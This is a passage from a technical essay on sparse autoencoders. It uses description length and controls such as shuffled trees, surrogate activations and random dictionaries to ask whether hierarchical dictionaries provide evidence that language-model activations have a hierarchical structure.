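They also trained flat BatchTopK SAEs of different widths on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and compared SAEs with the same test error. Description length was lowest at an intermediate width, where the atoms looked like pen strokes. Narrower dictionaries had atoms for small fragments of digits, and the widest had atoms that resembled whole digits from the dataset. Choosing by L0 alone would have favoured the widest dictionary. This is a good argument for using description length instead, but the experiment did not include a hierarchical dictionary.

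### The animal–bird example in bits

In this example, 20 percent of activations contain an animal and half of those contain a bird. Latents are simply on or off, so their sizes cost nothing. A latent that is on with probability $p$ costs on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits if the sender encodes it separately from the others. The absorbed dictionary has one latent for birds and one for other animals, each on 10 percent of the time, and costs $H(0.1) + H(0.1) = 0.938$ bits per activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this with a hierarchical code, which first transmits whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. That costs

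$$H(0.2) + 0.2 \times H(0.5) = 0.722 + 0.200 = 0.922.$$

There are only three possible activations, with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Their joint entropy, the smallest average cost that any lossless code can achieve, is

$$0.8\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.8} + 2 \times 0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1} = 0.922.$$

The hierarchical code therefore reaches the minimum, but the absorbed dictionary can reach it too if the sender encodes its two latents together, for instance by first transmitting whether either is on and then which one.

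| Dictionary | Latents encoded separately | Latents encoded jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful ("animal", and what distinguishes a bird) | 1.191 | 0.922 |
| Absorbed ("other animal" and "bird") | 0.938 | 0.922 |

The difference between the two columns is the mutual information of the latents, which measures how much knowing one latent reduces uncertainty about the other. It is 0.016 bits for the absorbed dictionary and 0.269 bits for the faithful one, whose "animal" latent is always on when "bird" is. When the latents are encoded separately, the faithful dictionary has the longer description, just as it has the higher L0. Its description is shorter only if its latents are encoded jointly and the absorbed dictionary's are encoded separately.

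Any two latents that are never on together allow such a saving, even if their concepts have nothing in common, so the saving does not require a hierarchy. Suppose that 10 percent of activations contain a corgi, another 10 percent contain a comma, and none contains both. Encoding the two latents separately takes 0.938 bits. Encoding whether either is present and, if so, which one takes 0.922 bits, exactly as with animals and birds.

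The comparison also changes if the code must transmit the sizes of active latents. At $B$ bits per size, the hierarchical code takes $0.922 + 0.3B$ bits and the separately encoded absorbed one takes $0.938 + 0.2B$, so the absorbed code is shorter once $B$ exceeds 0.16. When $B$ is 7, the lengths are 3.02 and 2.34 bits. A better code would not use 7 bits for the size of a bird latent if that size follows from the animal latent. But if the two sizes vary independently, the absorbed dictionary needs both numbers too.

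### Should a flat dictionary's latents be encoded jointly?

Ayonrinde and colleagues encode latents separately because they want the description length to reflect how easily a person can understand a code, and nobody can keep track of the possible interactions among thousands of latents. They therefore require that the explanation of a whole code be the sum of the explanations of its latents, and they add up the bits in the same way. They allow trees because each child has only one path to its root, so a reader can understand one tree without looking at the others.

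This rule is sensible for measuring readability, but it is a one-sided test of what the activations are like because it lets a code exploit only the dependencies between parents and children. If a tree gives the shortest code, that may be partly because the rule excluded codes that exploit other dependencies.

The rule also allows a researcher to encode the flat dictionary with a tree. After training, they can link each latent to at most one parent and encode it conditionally on that parent. The number of bits saved is the sum of the mutual information across the links, so the best tree maximises that sum. Grandien and colleagues found a hierarchy in a flat SAE, which suggests that flat dictionaries can be encoded in fewer bits this way.

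More general models of the latents are possible too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) fits an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, to the latents of flat SAEs. With $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is on and $-1$ if it is off, the model is

$$\log p(s) = c + \sum_i h_i\,s_i + \sum_{i<j} s_i\,s_j\,J_{ij}.$$

The constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and the $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires. $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together beyond what the other latents explain. The study uses these couplings to find groups of atoms that represent one curved region of activation space. The same probabilities could in principle define a code, but computing them exactly requires summing over every on–off pattern, which is infeasible for thousands of latents.

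### The gated two-level SAE in bits

For the gated two-level SAE of Muchane and colleagues, the possible savings are much larger than 0.016 bits. It chooses 32 of 16,384 parents, and naming them takes

$$\log_2\binom{16{,}384}{32} \approx 330 \text{ bits}.$$

Each parent then selects one of its 16 children, which adds $32 \times \log_2 16 = 128$ bits, for a total of 458 bits. Naming any 64 of the 278,528 atoms would take about 862 bits. The next table adds 7 bits for each active latent and includes flat dictionaries with about the same total.

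| Dictionary | Active latents | Bits to name the atoms | Bits for the latents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated two-level SAE | 64 | 458 | 448 | 906 |
| Flat, 16,384 atoms, as published | 32 | 330 | 224 | 554 |
| Flat, 16,384 atoms | 55 | 527 | 385 | 912 |
| Flat, 278,528 atoms | 43 | 602 | 301 | 903 |
| Flat, 278,528 atoms | 64 | 862 | 448 | 1,310 |

In the published comparison, the gated SAE could use over 60 percent more bits than its flat baseline. To match that number of bits, a flat SAE with 16,384 atoms would need about 55 active latents, more than the 32 it had but fewer than the 64 needed for an equal L0. A flat SAE with as many atoms as the gated one would need only about 43, because identifying each active atom takes more bits.

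The 862 bits are the length of a code that treats all sets of 64 atoms as equally likely. If a flat dictionary with 278,528 atoms learned exactly the gated SAE's codes, the sender could describe the tree to the receiver once and then also use 458 bits per activation. Describing the tree means naming the parent of each of the 262,144 children. At 14 bits per child, this takes 3.7 million bits, or less than 0.004 bits per activation for a billion activations. The saving of about 400 bits therefore depends on whether the codes follow a tree, not on whether the architecture forces them to.

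These counts would shrink for every dictionary if the code gave more common atoms shorter codewords, but not necessarily by the same amount. Identifying one of a parent's 16 children would still take 4 bits if all were equally common, but hardly any on average if the same child were nearly always selected.

### Precision, dictionary and residual

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare dictionaries at the same error and leave out the decoder. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, include all the costs:

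$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D).$$

The terms are the bits needed to encode which $k$ of the $G$ units are active, the latents $z$, the residual $r$ that the reconstruction misses, and the dictionary, whose bits are divided among $N$ activations. Here $\delta$ is the error the receiver accepts. Each term depends on choices that can change the ranking.

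The more precisely latents are stored, the more bits each additional active latent adds. A flat SAE with 16,384 atoms matches the gated SAE's description length with 47 active latents if their sizes take no bits, 51 if they take 3 bits each, and 57 if they take 12. The number approaches 64 as the precision rises further. Using the same precision for every latent also wastes bits. In Fel and colleagues' formula, a latent with variance $\sigma^2$ takes about $\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma^2/\delta)$ bits when active, and none if its variance is below $\delta$. This matters for the gated SAE because many of its child latents are weak. If children needed 3 bits and parents 7, the gated code would take 778 bits instead of 906, and a flat SAE with the same description length would have only about 46 active latents.

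The number of bits the dictionary adds per activation depends on how many activations share it. The receiver needs only the decoder, which has about 190 million numbers in the gated SAE, 38 million in a flat SAE with 16,384 atoms, and 642 million in a flat SAE with 278,528. At 16 bits per number, the totals per activation are as follows.

| Dictionary | Codes only | With decoder, 1 billion activations | With decoder, 10 million activations |
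|---|---|---|---|
| Gated two-level SAE | 906 | 909 | 1,210 |
| Flat, 16,384 atoms, 55 active | 912 | 913 | 972 |
| Flat, 278,528 atoms, 43 active | 903 | 914 | 1,930 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues simplify the calculation of description length by ignoring the decoder. This makes little difference for the billion activations that Muchane and colleagues collected. With only 10 million activations, the decoder's size determines the ranking, and the small flat dictionary gives a clearly shorter description than the other two if all three reconstruct equally well.

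They usually do not, and then the residual matters. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE left 30 percent of the variance unexplained at an L0 of 40, and its flat baseline 28 percent. Suppose the receiver wants a much smaller error than either, so that the sender has to transmit a correction in all 2,304 directions. If the Matryoshka SAE's residual is larger by the same factor in each direction, its correction costs

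$$2{,}304 \times \tfrac12 \log_2\frac{0.30}{0.28} \approx 115$$

bits more per activation. For a dictionary of 65,536 atoms, that is the price of six or seven additional latents at 7 bits each. If the receiver accepts 30 percent error, the extra cost is zero. A difference of two percentage points can thus be negligible or decisive, depending on $\delta$.

Fel and colleagues chose $\delta$ by rounding the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, more and more coarsely and measuring how well simple readouts still performed. Classification and segmentation hardly suffered until a fifth of the variance was lost, but depth estimation tolerated a loss of only about a tenth. The appropriate tolerance can therefore depend on what the activations are used for.

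The ranking of SAEs by description length may also reverse at a different tolerance. A reader of the online post asked whether one SAE might be better at low bit counts and another at high ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that they would expect this if every latent has the same precision, but had not tested it rigorously. Comparing description lengths at a single tolerance is therefore as incomplete as comparing SAEs at a single point on the reconstruction–sparsity frontier.

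*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) shows how to check whether such choices matter. It compares codes that use atoms in groups of different sizes. Groups of four gave the shortest description at error levels of 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent, and in all 216 combinations of storage cost, number of tokens and noise convention. A comparison between hierarchical and flat dictionaries would be more convincing with a similar check.

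### Measurements with blocks of atoms

Work on language models has mostly used simpler counts. An appendix to *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which concerns SAEs for rare concepts, compares two training objectives in bits, but its derivation assumes independent latents and equal decoder description lengths. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) also treats SAEs as codes, but uses L0 instead of bits and leaves out the decoder.

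Fel and colleagues' measurements on DINOv3 are more complete. Their dictionaries consist of *blocks*, small groups of atoms that switch on together, and a block can represent a concept that varies in several ways, such as the orientation of a curve. Identifying which 16 of 4,096 four-atom blocks are active takes about 148 bits, whereas identifying any 64 active atoms among the same 16,384 takes about 600.

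Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries, including flat ones with a single atom per block. One design makes the atoms inside each block perpendicular. At a tolerance of 20 percent, its descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four atoms, at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. A second design doesn't require perpendicular atoms, and its best block size was one, two or three, so the flat version was shortest in some settings. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and trust only the general direction of the effect.

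Their curves vary the size of the blocks while keeping the number of blocks and of active blocks fixed. A code with three atoms per block has three times as many atoms and latents as the flat code it is compared with, and identifying the active units takes the same number of bits in both. Its advantage must come from a smaller residual, which saves more bits than the extra latents and atoms add. To see whether grouping itself helps, one should compare the shortest description length achieved by any flat code in the whole experiment with the shortest achieved by any block code.

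If the advantage holds up, it is evidence of structure but not necessarily of hierarchy. Ayonrinde and colleagues count such groups as a special case of a tree, in which children are always active when their parent is. But such a group has no general atom that stays active when the specific ones are off, so nothing in it corresponds to "dog" without a breed. A structured code can evidently be shorter than a flat one without representing any relation between general and specific concepts.

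Training can also miss the shortest code. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, generated data from 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices. Block dictionaries recovered the features much better than an ordinary SAE with as many parameters, but they still split some features between two blocks, even when the features were independent and there were exactly as many blocks as features. Which curved features were affected depended on the random seed, and every feature had its own block in at least one of ten runs.

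They then included blocks of one, two and three dimensions in the dictionary, hoping that each feature would be represented by a block of the right size. According to their measurements, this arrangement would have had a lower loss than blocks of equal size. They tried four selection rules, including one they call an MDL score, which subtracts a penalty for each dimension. The score is used only to choose the active blocks and does not count bits. Training did not find the lower-loss arrangement under any of the four rules. A measured description length therefore includes the effects of training failures, just as a measured reconstruction error does.

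### Prequential coding and marginal likelihood

A two-part code requires a decision about how precisely to transmit the decoder. *Prequential coding* avoids this by never transmitting it. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained model. The sender encodes the first batch of activations using that model's predictions, both of them train on the batch, and the updated model encodes the next batch. The total length is

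$$-\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

plus a constant for rounding the activations, which is the same for every model. A dictionary with too many atoms pays for them by predicting badly until it has seen enough data. The total therefore rewards a dictionary that learns quickly as well as one that ends up with a low error.

The *marginal likelihood* approaches the same problem through Bayesian statistics. For a type of model $M$ with parameters $\theta$, it is the probability of all the data $X$ averaged over the parameter values that seemed possible beforehand:

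$$p(X \mid M) = \int p(X \mid \theta, M)\,p(\theta \mid M)\,d\theta.$$

The negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood is also a code length. It equals the prequential total if each prediction averages over the parameters that remain plausible after the earlier data. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the kind of likelihood ratio needed to infer hierarchy. If one model's total code is $b$ bits shorter, the ratio is $2^b$ in its favour, so a ten-bit difference means the data support that model about a thousand times more strongly.

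In the animal–bird example, a sender who knows beforehand that every bird is an animal must learn two probabilities, one for animals and one for birds among animals. A sender who does not know this must learn three, to allow for birds that are not animals. Learning the extra probability from $N$ activations adds about $\tfrac12\log_2 N$ bits to the description, or about ten bits for a million activations. Assuming the right hierarchy therefore shortens the description, even with joint encoding. But this reduction occurs once per relation, not once per activation, so it matters mainly when data are scarce or relations are very numerous.

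Neither method works directly on an SAE, because an SAE outputs a reconstruction, not a probability. A researcher has to add probability distributions for which latents are on, for their sizes and for the residual. The usual training losses already imply such distributions. Fel and colleagues assume that each block is on independently with a fixed probability, that an active block's latents are spread uniformly over a ball, and that the noise is Gaussian. They prove that the most probable code then minimises the squared error plus a fixed penalty per active block. With one atom per block, this is a penalty on L0. A gated dictionary corresponds to a different assumption, that a child has zero probability of being on when its parent is off. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for each atom used anywhere in the data,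 and interprets the resulting loss as a form of Bayesian model selection.

The exact probability of an activation is a sum over every set of latents that might have produced it, and there are far too many sets to compute. Using only the code that the encoder finds makes the description longer than necessary, so a dictionary with a poor encoder looks worse than it is. The amortisation gap therefore affects bits as well as squared error. Large datasets also make the effects of wrong assumptions look decisive. A difference of 0.016 bits per activation adds up to 16,000 bits over a million activations, but if it arises because one model assumes a better shape for the noise, it has nothing to do with hierarchy.

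### The shortest code and the true concepts

Even a perfectly measured description length can favour the wrong atoms. Mencattini and colleagues analyse activations that are sums of perpendicular unit vectors, one for each concept. If every atom matches exactly one concept, leaving out a concept that is present with probability $p$ lowers the average L0 by $p$ and raises the average squared error by $p$. Under their simplifying assumptions, the error and L0 of such a dictionary add up to the average number of active concepts. An atom that combines two concepts can do better, because it removes two units of error with one latent when both are present. The more often concepts occur together, the more mixing them improves the trade-off. In simulations with 20 concepts in six dimensions, forcing atoms to be purer raised the error or L0.

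The same can happen when we measure description length in bits. Suppose concepts A and B each occur with probability 0.2. A dictionary can have two atoms, one for each concept, or three, one for each of "A only", "B only" and "both".

| Probability that A and B occur together | Two atoms, encoded separately | Three atoms, encoded separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (independent) | 1.444 | 1.511 |
| 0.18 (nearly always together) | 1.444 | 0.963 |

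When A and B are independent, the dictionary with the two true concepts gives the shorter code. When they nearly always occur together, the dictionary with the mixed atom needs a third fewer bits, although the data still consist of the same two concepts. Ayonrinde and colleagues see this as a sensible criterion for when splitting is worthwhile, and I agree as far as compression is concerned. Encoding the latents jointly removes the preference for the wrong atoms, but also any preference for the right ones, because both dictionaries then need the same number of bits (0.951 in the second case). If each code in one dictionary corresponds to exactly one code in the other, their joint entropies are equal, so the number of bits used for codes can't show which dictionary is right.

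For real models, researchers have no list of true concepts to check the winning dictionary against. Mencattini and colleagues derived conditions that any good substitute measure of mixing should meet. They tested the widely used measures on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2, and found that none clearly met the conditions.

A defender of description length can reply that compressibility is a property of the data. Only $2^n$ different messages have $n$ bits, so a code that shortens some activations has to lengthen others. If the latents were independent, a tree-based code fixed in advance would beat the best code that encodes each latent separately by $b$ bits or more with probability at most $2^{-b}$. A saving of 100 bits on new activations therefore practically rules out independence, regardless of how the atoms are interpreted.

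The reply is correct, but it shows only that the latents depend on one another, as the corgi and the comma also do. Description length would favour a tree in particular only if the tree-based code were shorter than other joint codes that are equally free to use dependencies, counting the bits needed to learn them. That result would support hierarchy as a pattern of co-occurrence. Whether the network represents "corgi" as "dog" plus a difference depends on the directions, so the description length of the dictionary is more relevant to that question than the length of the codes. The gated two-level SAE confines each parent's 16 children to four dimensions, and so describes them with 9,280 numbers instead of 36,864. If it could do this without a larger residual than a flat dictionary with free directions, the saving would be evidence that related concepts share a small subspace.

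## Which controls would make the comparison evidence of hierarchy?

Extra parameters, a stronger encoder or a more helpful training loss could give a method a better trade-off on any activations, hierarchical or not. The controls worth adding are therefore experiments where hierarchy and these other explanations predict different results.

### How far a result should move belief

Suppose a researcher is 50 percent confident that a model's activations are hierarchical, meaning that a tree of general and specific features fits them. (The probabilities here are invented.) The researcher expects a hierarchical dictionary to beat a flat one with probability 0.6 if the activations are hierarchical and 0.5 if they are not. The hierarchical dictionary does beat the flat one, so the researcher next compares the learned tree with shuffled versions of it. The researcher expects the learned tree to do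 clearly better with probability 0.5 if the activations are hierarchical, but only 0.05 if they are not.

| Result | Probability if hierarchical | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hierarchical dictionary leads | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 55% |
| It leads, and its tree beats the shuffled trees | 0.30 | 0.025 | 12 | 92% |
| It leads, but its tree does no better than the shuffled trees | 0.30 | 0.475 | 0.63 | 39% |

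The lead alone raises the researcher's confidence by only five points because it would be almost as likely without a hierarchy. Repeating the comparison on ten more language models would not multiply the ratio by 1.2 each time. If extra parameters caused the first lead, they would probably cause leads on the other models too.

The 0.5 also averages over very different ways that activations could lack a hierarchy. They might be sums of independent features, or they might contain features that often occur together although neither is more general. Each control excludes only some of these possibilities.

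| Control | If the tree fits the activations | If the lead has another source |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled parent–child links | Error rises | Error stays about the same |
| Arbitrary groups of equal size | Most of the lead disappears | The lead remains |
| One sparse solver for both dictionaries | The tree adds little error, and the lead remains | The lead disappears if it came from the encoder |
| Flat dictionary started from the hierarchical atoms | Its codes stay parent-closed | Its codes break the tree's rules as error falls |
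| Several seeds and equal tuning | The lead exceeds the spread between runs | The lead disappears if it came from chance or tuning |
| Surrogate activations without a hierarchy | The lead shrinks | The lead stays the same |

### Shuffled links

The timing of the shuffle matters. In the gated two-level SAE, every parent starts training with random weights and its own set of random children, so exchanging the children before training only renames random atoms. The result should differ no more than it would with another seed. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the corresponding fact about flat SAEs, that reordering the atoms leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

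Exchanging children after training has the opposite problem. Each child has learned to reconstruct what its own parent leaves out, so moving it to another parent will raise the error even if the groups don't correspond to general and specific concepts.

A better test starts from atoms trained without a tree. A researcher could train a flat dictionary, infer a tree from its latents on half of the data, and then encode the other half, allowing a child to be active only when its parent is. The researcher would repeat the encoding with several hundred shuffled trees. Each shuffled tree should keep the number of children per parent and swap children only between parents that are active about equally often, because a parent that is almost always active barely restricts its children.

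Two topics that often appear together would pass this version of the test even if neither includes the other, so passing shows that the latents are dependent, but not necessarily that one is more general than the other. The test could also miss a real hierarchy, because flat dictionaries tend to absorb parents into their children, so that a child latent can be active without its parent.

Cao and colleagues assign dead atoms to parents in the Tree SAE without considering what those atoms represent, so the links carry little meaning when first made. Randomising which dead atom goes to which parent would therefore change almost nothing, and randomising the number of children would mainly test how well the method prevents dead atoms.

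In the forest SAE, by contrast, similarity determines the parents, so assigning them at random would be a real change. Luo and colleagues did not try this, but they did fix the tree early in training instead of updating it. Mismatches between parents and children rose from 21.3 to 24.2, while the flat baseline had 36.1. The fixed tree thus kept about four fifths of the improvement over the baseline, even though it was chosen before the atoms had settled. This suggests that atoms adapt considerably to whatever tree they are given, although the early tree was not random. They report only the mismatches for this experiment, so it does not show how the choice of tree affects reconstruction.

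No published study appears to have trained a hierarchical dictionary on language-model activations and compared its reconstruction with that of a shuffled tree. In the nearest experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the members of WordNet families with members of other families, keeping the family sizes where possible. Their main correlations passed, but a different statistic at layer 11 fell within the range of the 500 random groupings ($p = 0.108$), so a measure can fail this control. However, the random families did not jointly match the real ones in word frequency, atom length, depth in the hierarchy and similarity of spelling. The experiment also used flat SAEs and tested the directions of their atoms, not their reconstruction error.

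*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests linear maps that decode a concept's parent, and shuffles the parent labels as a control. Shuffling reduced accuracy from 74–84 percent to below 2 percent in four language models. Much of this drop was inevitable, because every concept received a wrong parent and a map that is right 84 percent of the time could then match at most 16 percent of the shuffled labels. The maps had also been fitted to the correct labels. A stricter control would fit new maps to shuffled labels and test them on concepts left out of the fitting.

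### Arbitrary groups of equal size

The gated two-level SAE might achieve a better trade-off because it can store many additional atoms and evaluate only a few of them for each activation. To test this, a researcher could keep the groups and their sizes but choose the active groups by a rule unrelated to general concepts.

A suitable rule for activating the groups is hard to find. If the rule depends on something irrelevant, such as a token's position in the text, each child receives a random sample of activations and cannot specialise. Almost any sensible dictionary would beat this control. A stronger control gives each group a fixed random direction and switches the group on when the activation points strongly in that direction. But similar activations point in similar directions, so even random groups would collect related activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, about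 30 percent of the latents in an SAE with a frozen random encoder had interpretability scores above 0.7.

A third version learns which groups to activate but removes each parent's own atom from the reconstruction. The same number of ordinary atoms, which can fire freely, replace the removed ones to keep the budget equal. If this version matched the gated SAE, grouping would explain the gated SAE's lead, and a shared "dog" component would not be necessary. If it did worse, that would be evidence that the parent's atom contributes to the lead, unless removing it had also made the groups harder to train.

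### The same solver and the same starting atoms

Giving both dictionaries the same sparse solver also makes it possible to measure what the tree costs. For fixed atoms $D$, the difference between the lowest errors with and without the tree's rules

$$E(\mathcal{H}_k, D) - E(\mathcal{F}_k, D)$$

is the error that the tree adds with those atoms. It should be small if the tree fits, and smaller than for shuffled trees.

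Finding an exact solution is usually impractical, and approximate solvers can put the tree at a disadvantage. A solver that adds one atom at a time may never add a useful child if its parent doesn't help on its own, so the solver should be able to add both together. Synthetic data can be small enough for an exact search. Plascencia names a comparison with exact coding as a next step, which would show how much of the excess density in Plascencia's SAEs came from their encoders.

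Another control is to copy the hierarchical dictionary's atoms and encoder into a flat dictionary without the tree's rules, then train both for the same additional time. If the new flat dictionary beats one trained from random weights, hierarchical training provided a better starting point. If its atoms also remain active only when their parents are, the tree probably suits the data.

The outcome could mislead in either direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that training moves away from correct atoms when L0 is too low, so codes that stop being parent-closed would not rule out a hierarchy. Codes that remain parent-closed might do so only because atoms move little during training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tracks a JumpReLU SAE whose variance explained reached 0.80 after 5 percent of the training steps and 0.86 by the end, while most atoms had hardly turned from their random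 starting directions. Starting a second flat dictionary from atoms that show absorption would help. If both dictionaries moved towards parent-closed codes, that would be much stronger evidence than if each stayed near its starting point.

### Seeds and tuning

How many seeds a comparison needs depends on the measure. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports these means and standard deviations over three seeds:

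| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.001 |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.721 | 0.026 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.049 |

Sparse probing tests how well one latent detects a known concept. Causal editing tests whether changing latents alters one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. A difference of 0.02 in variance explained is far larger than the variation between seeds, but the same difference in sparse probing or causal editing could easily be chance.

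Tuning the designs equally requires a rule chosen in advance. For instance, researchers could try 20 combinations of settings for each design, choose the best on validation data, and retrain it with new seeds. This still favours designs with fewer settings, since 20 trials cover two settings much better than six. Reporting how the best result improves with the number of trials would show whether either design needed more trials.

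Training with more seeds cannot correct a failure that every run shares. Plascencia trained 20 SAEs for each combination of settings, and their final losses matched to three decimal places, yet none recovered the true features. All 20 used the same features and training data. Supporting a claim about hierarchical data in general requires new datasets as well as new starting weights.

### Surrogate activations

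To create activations without a hierarchy, a researcher could measure the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the real ones and draw new vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same values. These surrogates would have the same variance as the real activations in every direction. Any lead that depended only on those variances should also appear in the surrogates.

However, Gaussian surrogates remove much more than hierarchy. In the animal–bird example, they would preserve the covariance of 0.08 between the "animal" and "bird" directions, but every activation would contain some amount of both, so the features would no longer be sparse. If a lead disappeared on these surrogates, it might have depended on sparse features of any kind, hierarchical or not.

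In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on synthetic sums of sparse features and on Gaussian vectors with the same mean and variance. At equal variance explained, the codes were much sparser for the sums than for the Gaussian vectors. The gap became much smaller after both datasets had passed through a small network with random weights. Sparse structure alone can therefore separate real data from Gaussian surrogates.

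A better surrogate stays sparse. The researcher trains a flat dictionary and shuffles each latent's values across activations, independently of the other latents. This preserves how often and how strongly each latent fires but breaks the link between parents and children. Multiplying the shuffled latents by the atoms gives new vectors $x'$ with mean $\mu'$ and covariance $\Sigma'$. A linear correction then restores the original values:

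$$x'' = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}\,\Sigma'^{-1/2}\,(x' - \mu').$$

The corrected vectors are still sparse sums, because the correction applies the same linear map to every atom.

If the flat dictionary's "corgi" atom has absorbed the "dog" direction, shuffling the latents leaves that direction in place, so this surrogate loses the hierarchy of co-occurrence but keeps some of the hierarchy of directions. The surrogate may also favour flat dictionaries, because a flat dictionary generated it. Building a second version from the hierarchical dictionary's atoms would show whether the choice of dictionary matters.

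### The crossed design

A crossed design trains both kinds of dictionary on real activations and on surrogates, like the earlier comparison of synthetic data with and without trees. For each dataset, the hierarchical dictionary's advantage $A$ is its variance explained minus the flat dictionary's, at matched budgets. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{surrogate}}.$$

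Extra parameters or a better encoder may help the hierarchical dictionary on both datasets, and any benefit common to both cancels in $\Delta$. If they give it a lead of 0.03 on each, $\Delta$ is zero. If the standard deviation between seeds is $s$ in each of the four conditions, and each condition has $r$ seeds, the standard error of $\Delta$ is $2s/\sqrt{r}$. For $s = 0.001$ and five seeds per condition, it is about 0.0009, so the design could detect quite small changes.

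A positive $\Delta$ supports the tree, but a hierarchy does not always produce one. In the animal–bird example, suppose the surrogate shuffles the bird component across activations. Birds remain as common as before, but 8 percent of activations now contain the bird component without an animal. Each dictionary has two atoms, and the gated one allows its second atom to fire only with its first. The table shows the lowest L0 at which each can reconstruct everything, either when the concepts are simply on or off or when their strengths vary independently. (To represent a bird component alone, the gated dictionary has to switch its parent on at a negligible strength.)

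| Strengths | Data | Flat L0 | Gated L0 | Gated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On or off | Nested | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| On or off | Shuffled | 0.30 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Varying | Nested | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Varying | Shuffled | 0.30 | 0.38 | −0.08 |

(The last column is the flat L0 minus the gated L0.)

When strengths vary, the hierarchy improves the gated dictionary's relative position by 0.08, as expected. When concepts are either on or off, its position worsens by 0.02, because absorption lets the flat dictionary gain more from the nesting. Fixing the atoms at "animal" and "bird" in both dictionaries would prevent absorption and turn this loss into a 0.08 improvement. The crossed design is therefore more informative if the researcher also runs it with the same atoms and solver for both dictionaries.

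*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* contains a partial precedent. On independent synthetic features, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs explained similar amounts of variance. On the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, whose features form trees, the Matryoshka SAE explained 0.773 of the variance with 20 active latents, against 0.799 for BatchTopK, and 0.840 against 0.891 with 100. So it did worse relative to BatchTopK on the hierarchical data. The two datasets also differ in their dimensions, number of features and correlations, so the trees may not be the reason. The Matryoshka SAE's atoms also matched the true features less well than those of any other design, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found the opposite on the same benchmark, so training settings evidently matter a good deal.

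Synthetic data let researchers change the hierarchy alone, but only if they control how often each feature fires. In Plascencia's generator, making a feature the child of another also makes it fire less often, from once in 32 samples to once in 1,024. A dictionary that does worse on the nested data might do so only because it misses rare features. A fair comparison needs data without nesting in which the same features are equally rare.

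### Random dictionaries

Atoms that have learned little can reconstruct activations fairly well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary flat SAEs with versions whose atoms stay at their random starting directions or within a fixed angle of them. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. The cosine is the minimum allowed between an atom and its starting direction.

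| Minimum cosine | Largest learned share of an atom's squared length | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

According to the paper's summary, the random baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The probing result comes from a frozen dictionary whose random atoms follow the covariance of the activations, and the editing result comes from a different baseline, the version with a minimum cosine of 0.80.

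"Match" is too strong a word for the reconstruction results. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across three model layers, but had a significant advantage in only 21 for probing and 20 for editing. The version with a minimum cosine of 0.80 leaves 45 percent more variance unexplained than the fully trained SAE.

That version is also less random than it sounds. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, an atom can keep a cosine of 0.80 with its starting direction and still have a cosine of 0.60 with a perpendicular direction that represents a real concept. By the paper's calculation, such an atom has practically no chance of reaching an arbitrary concept's exact direction, but that doesn't rule out partial alignment. In the table, variance explained rises from 0.430 to 0.691 when only a tenth of the squared length can change, which suggests that the learned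 part matters.

The experiment still limits what reconstruction can show, because an SAE can explain nearly 80 percent of the variance without being free to point its atoms directly at concepts. The same baselines would be useful for hierarchical designs, which the paper tests only on synthetic data. A researcher could compare a gated SAE with its flat counterpart after freezing random atoms in both. The random parents and children would have no relation in meaning, so any lead for the gated SAE would have to come from its architecture or encoder. If that lead were as large as the one between the trained SAEs, learned hierarchical atoms would not be needed to explain the trained SAEs' result. A smaller lead would be harder to interpret, because additional atoms may improve reconstruction by a different amount when their directions are random than when they are learned.

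### Randomly initialised transformers

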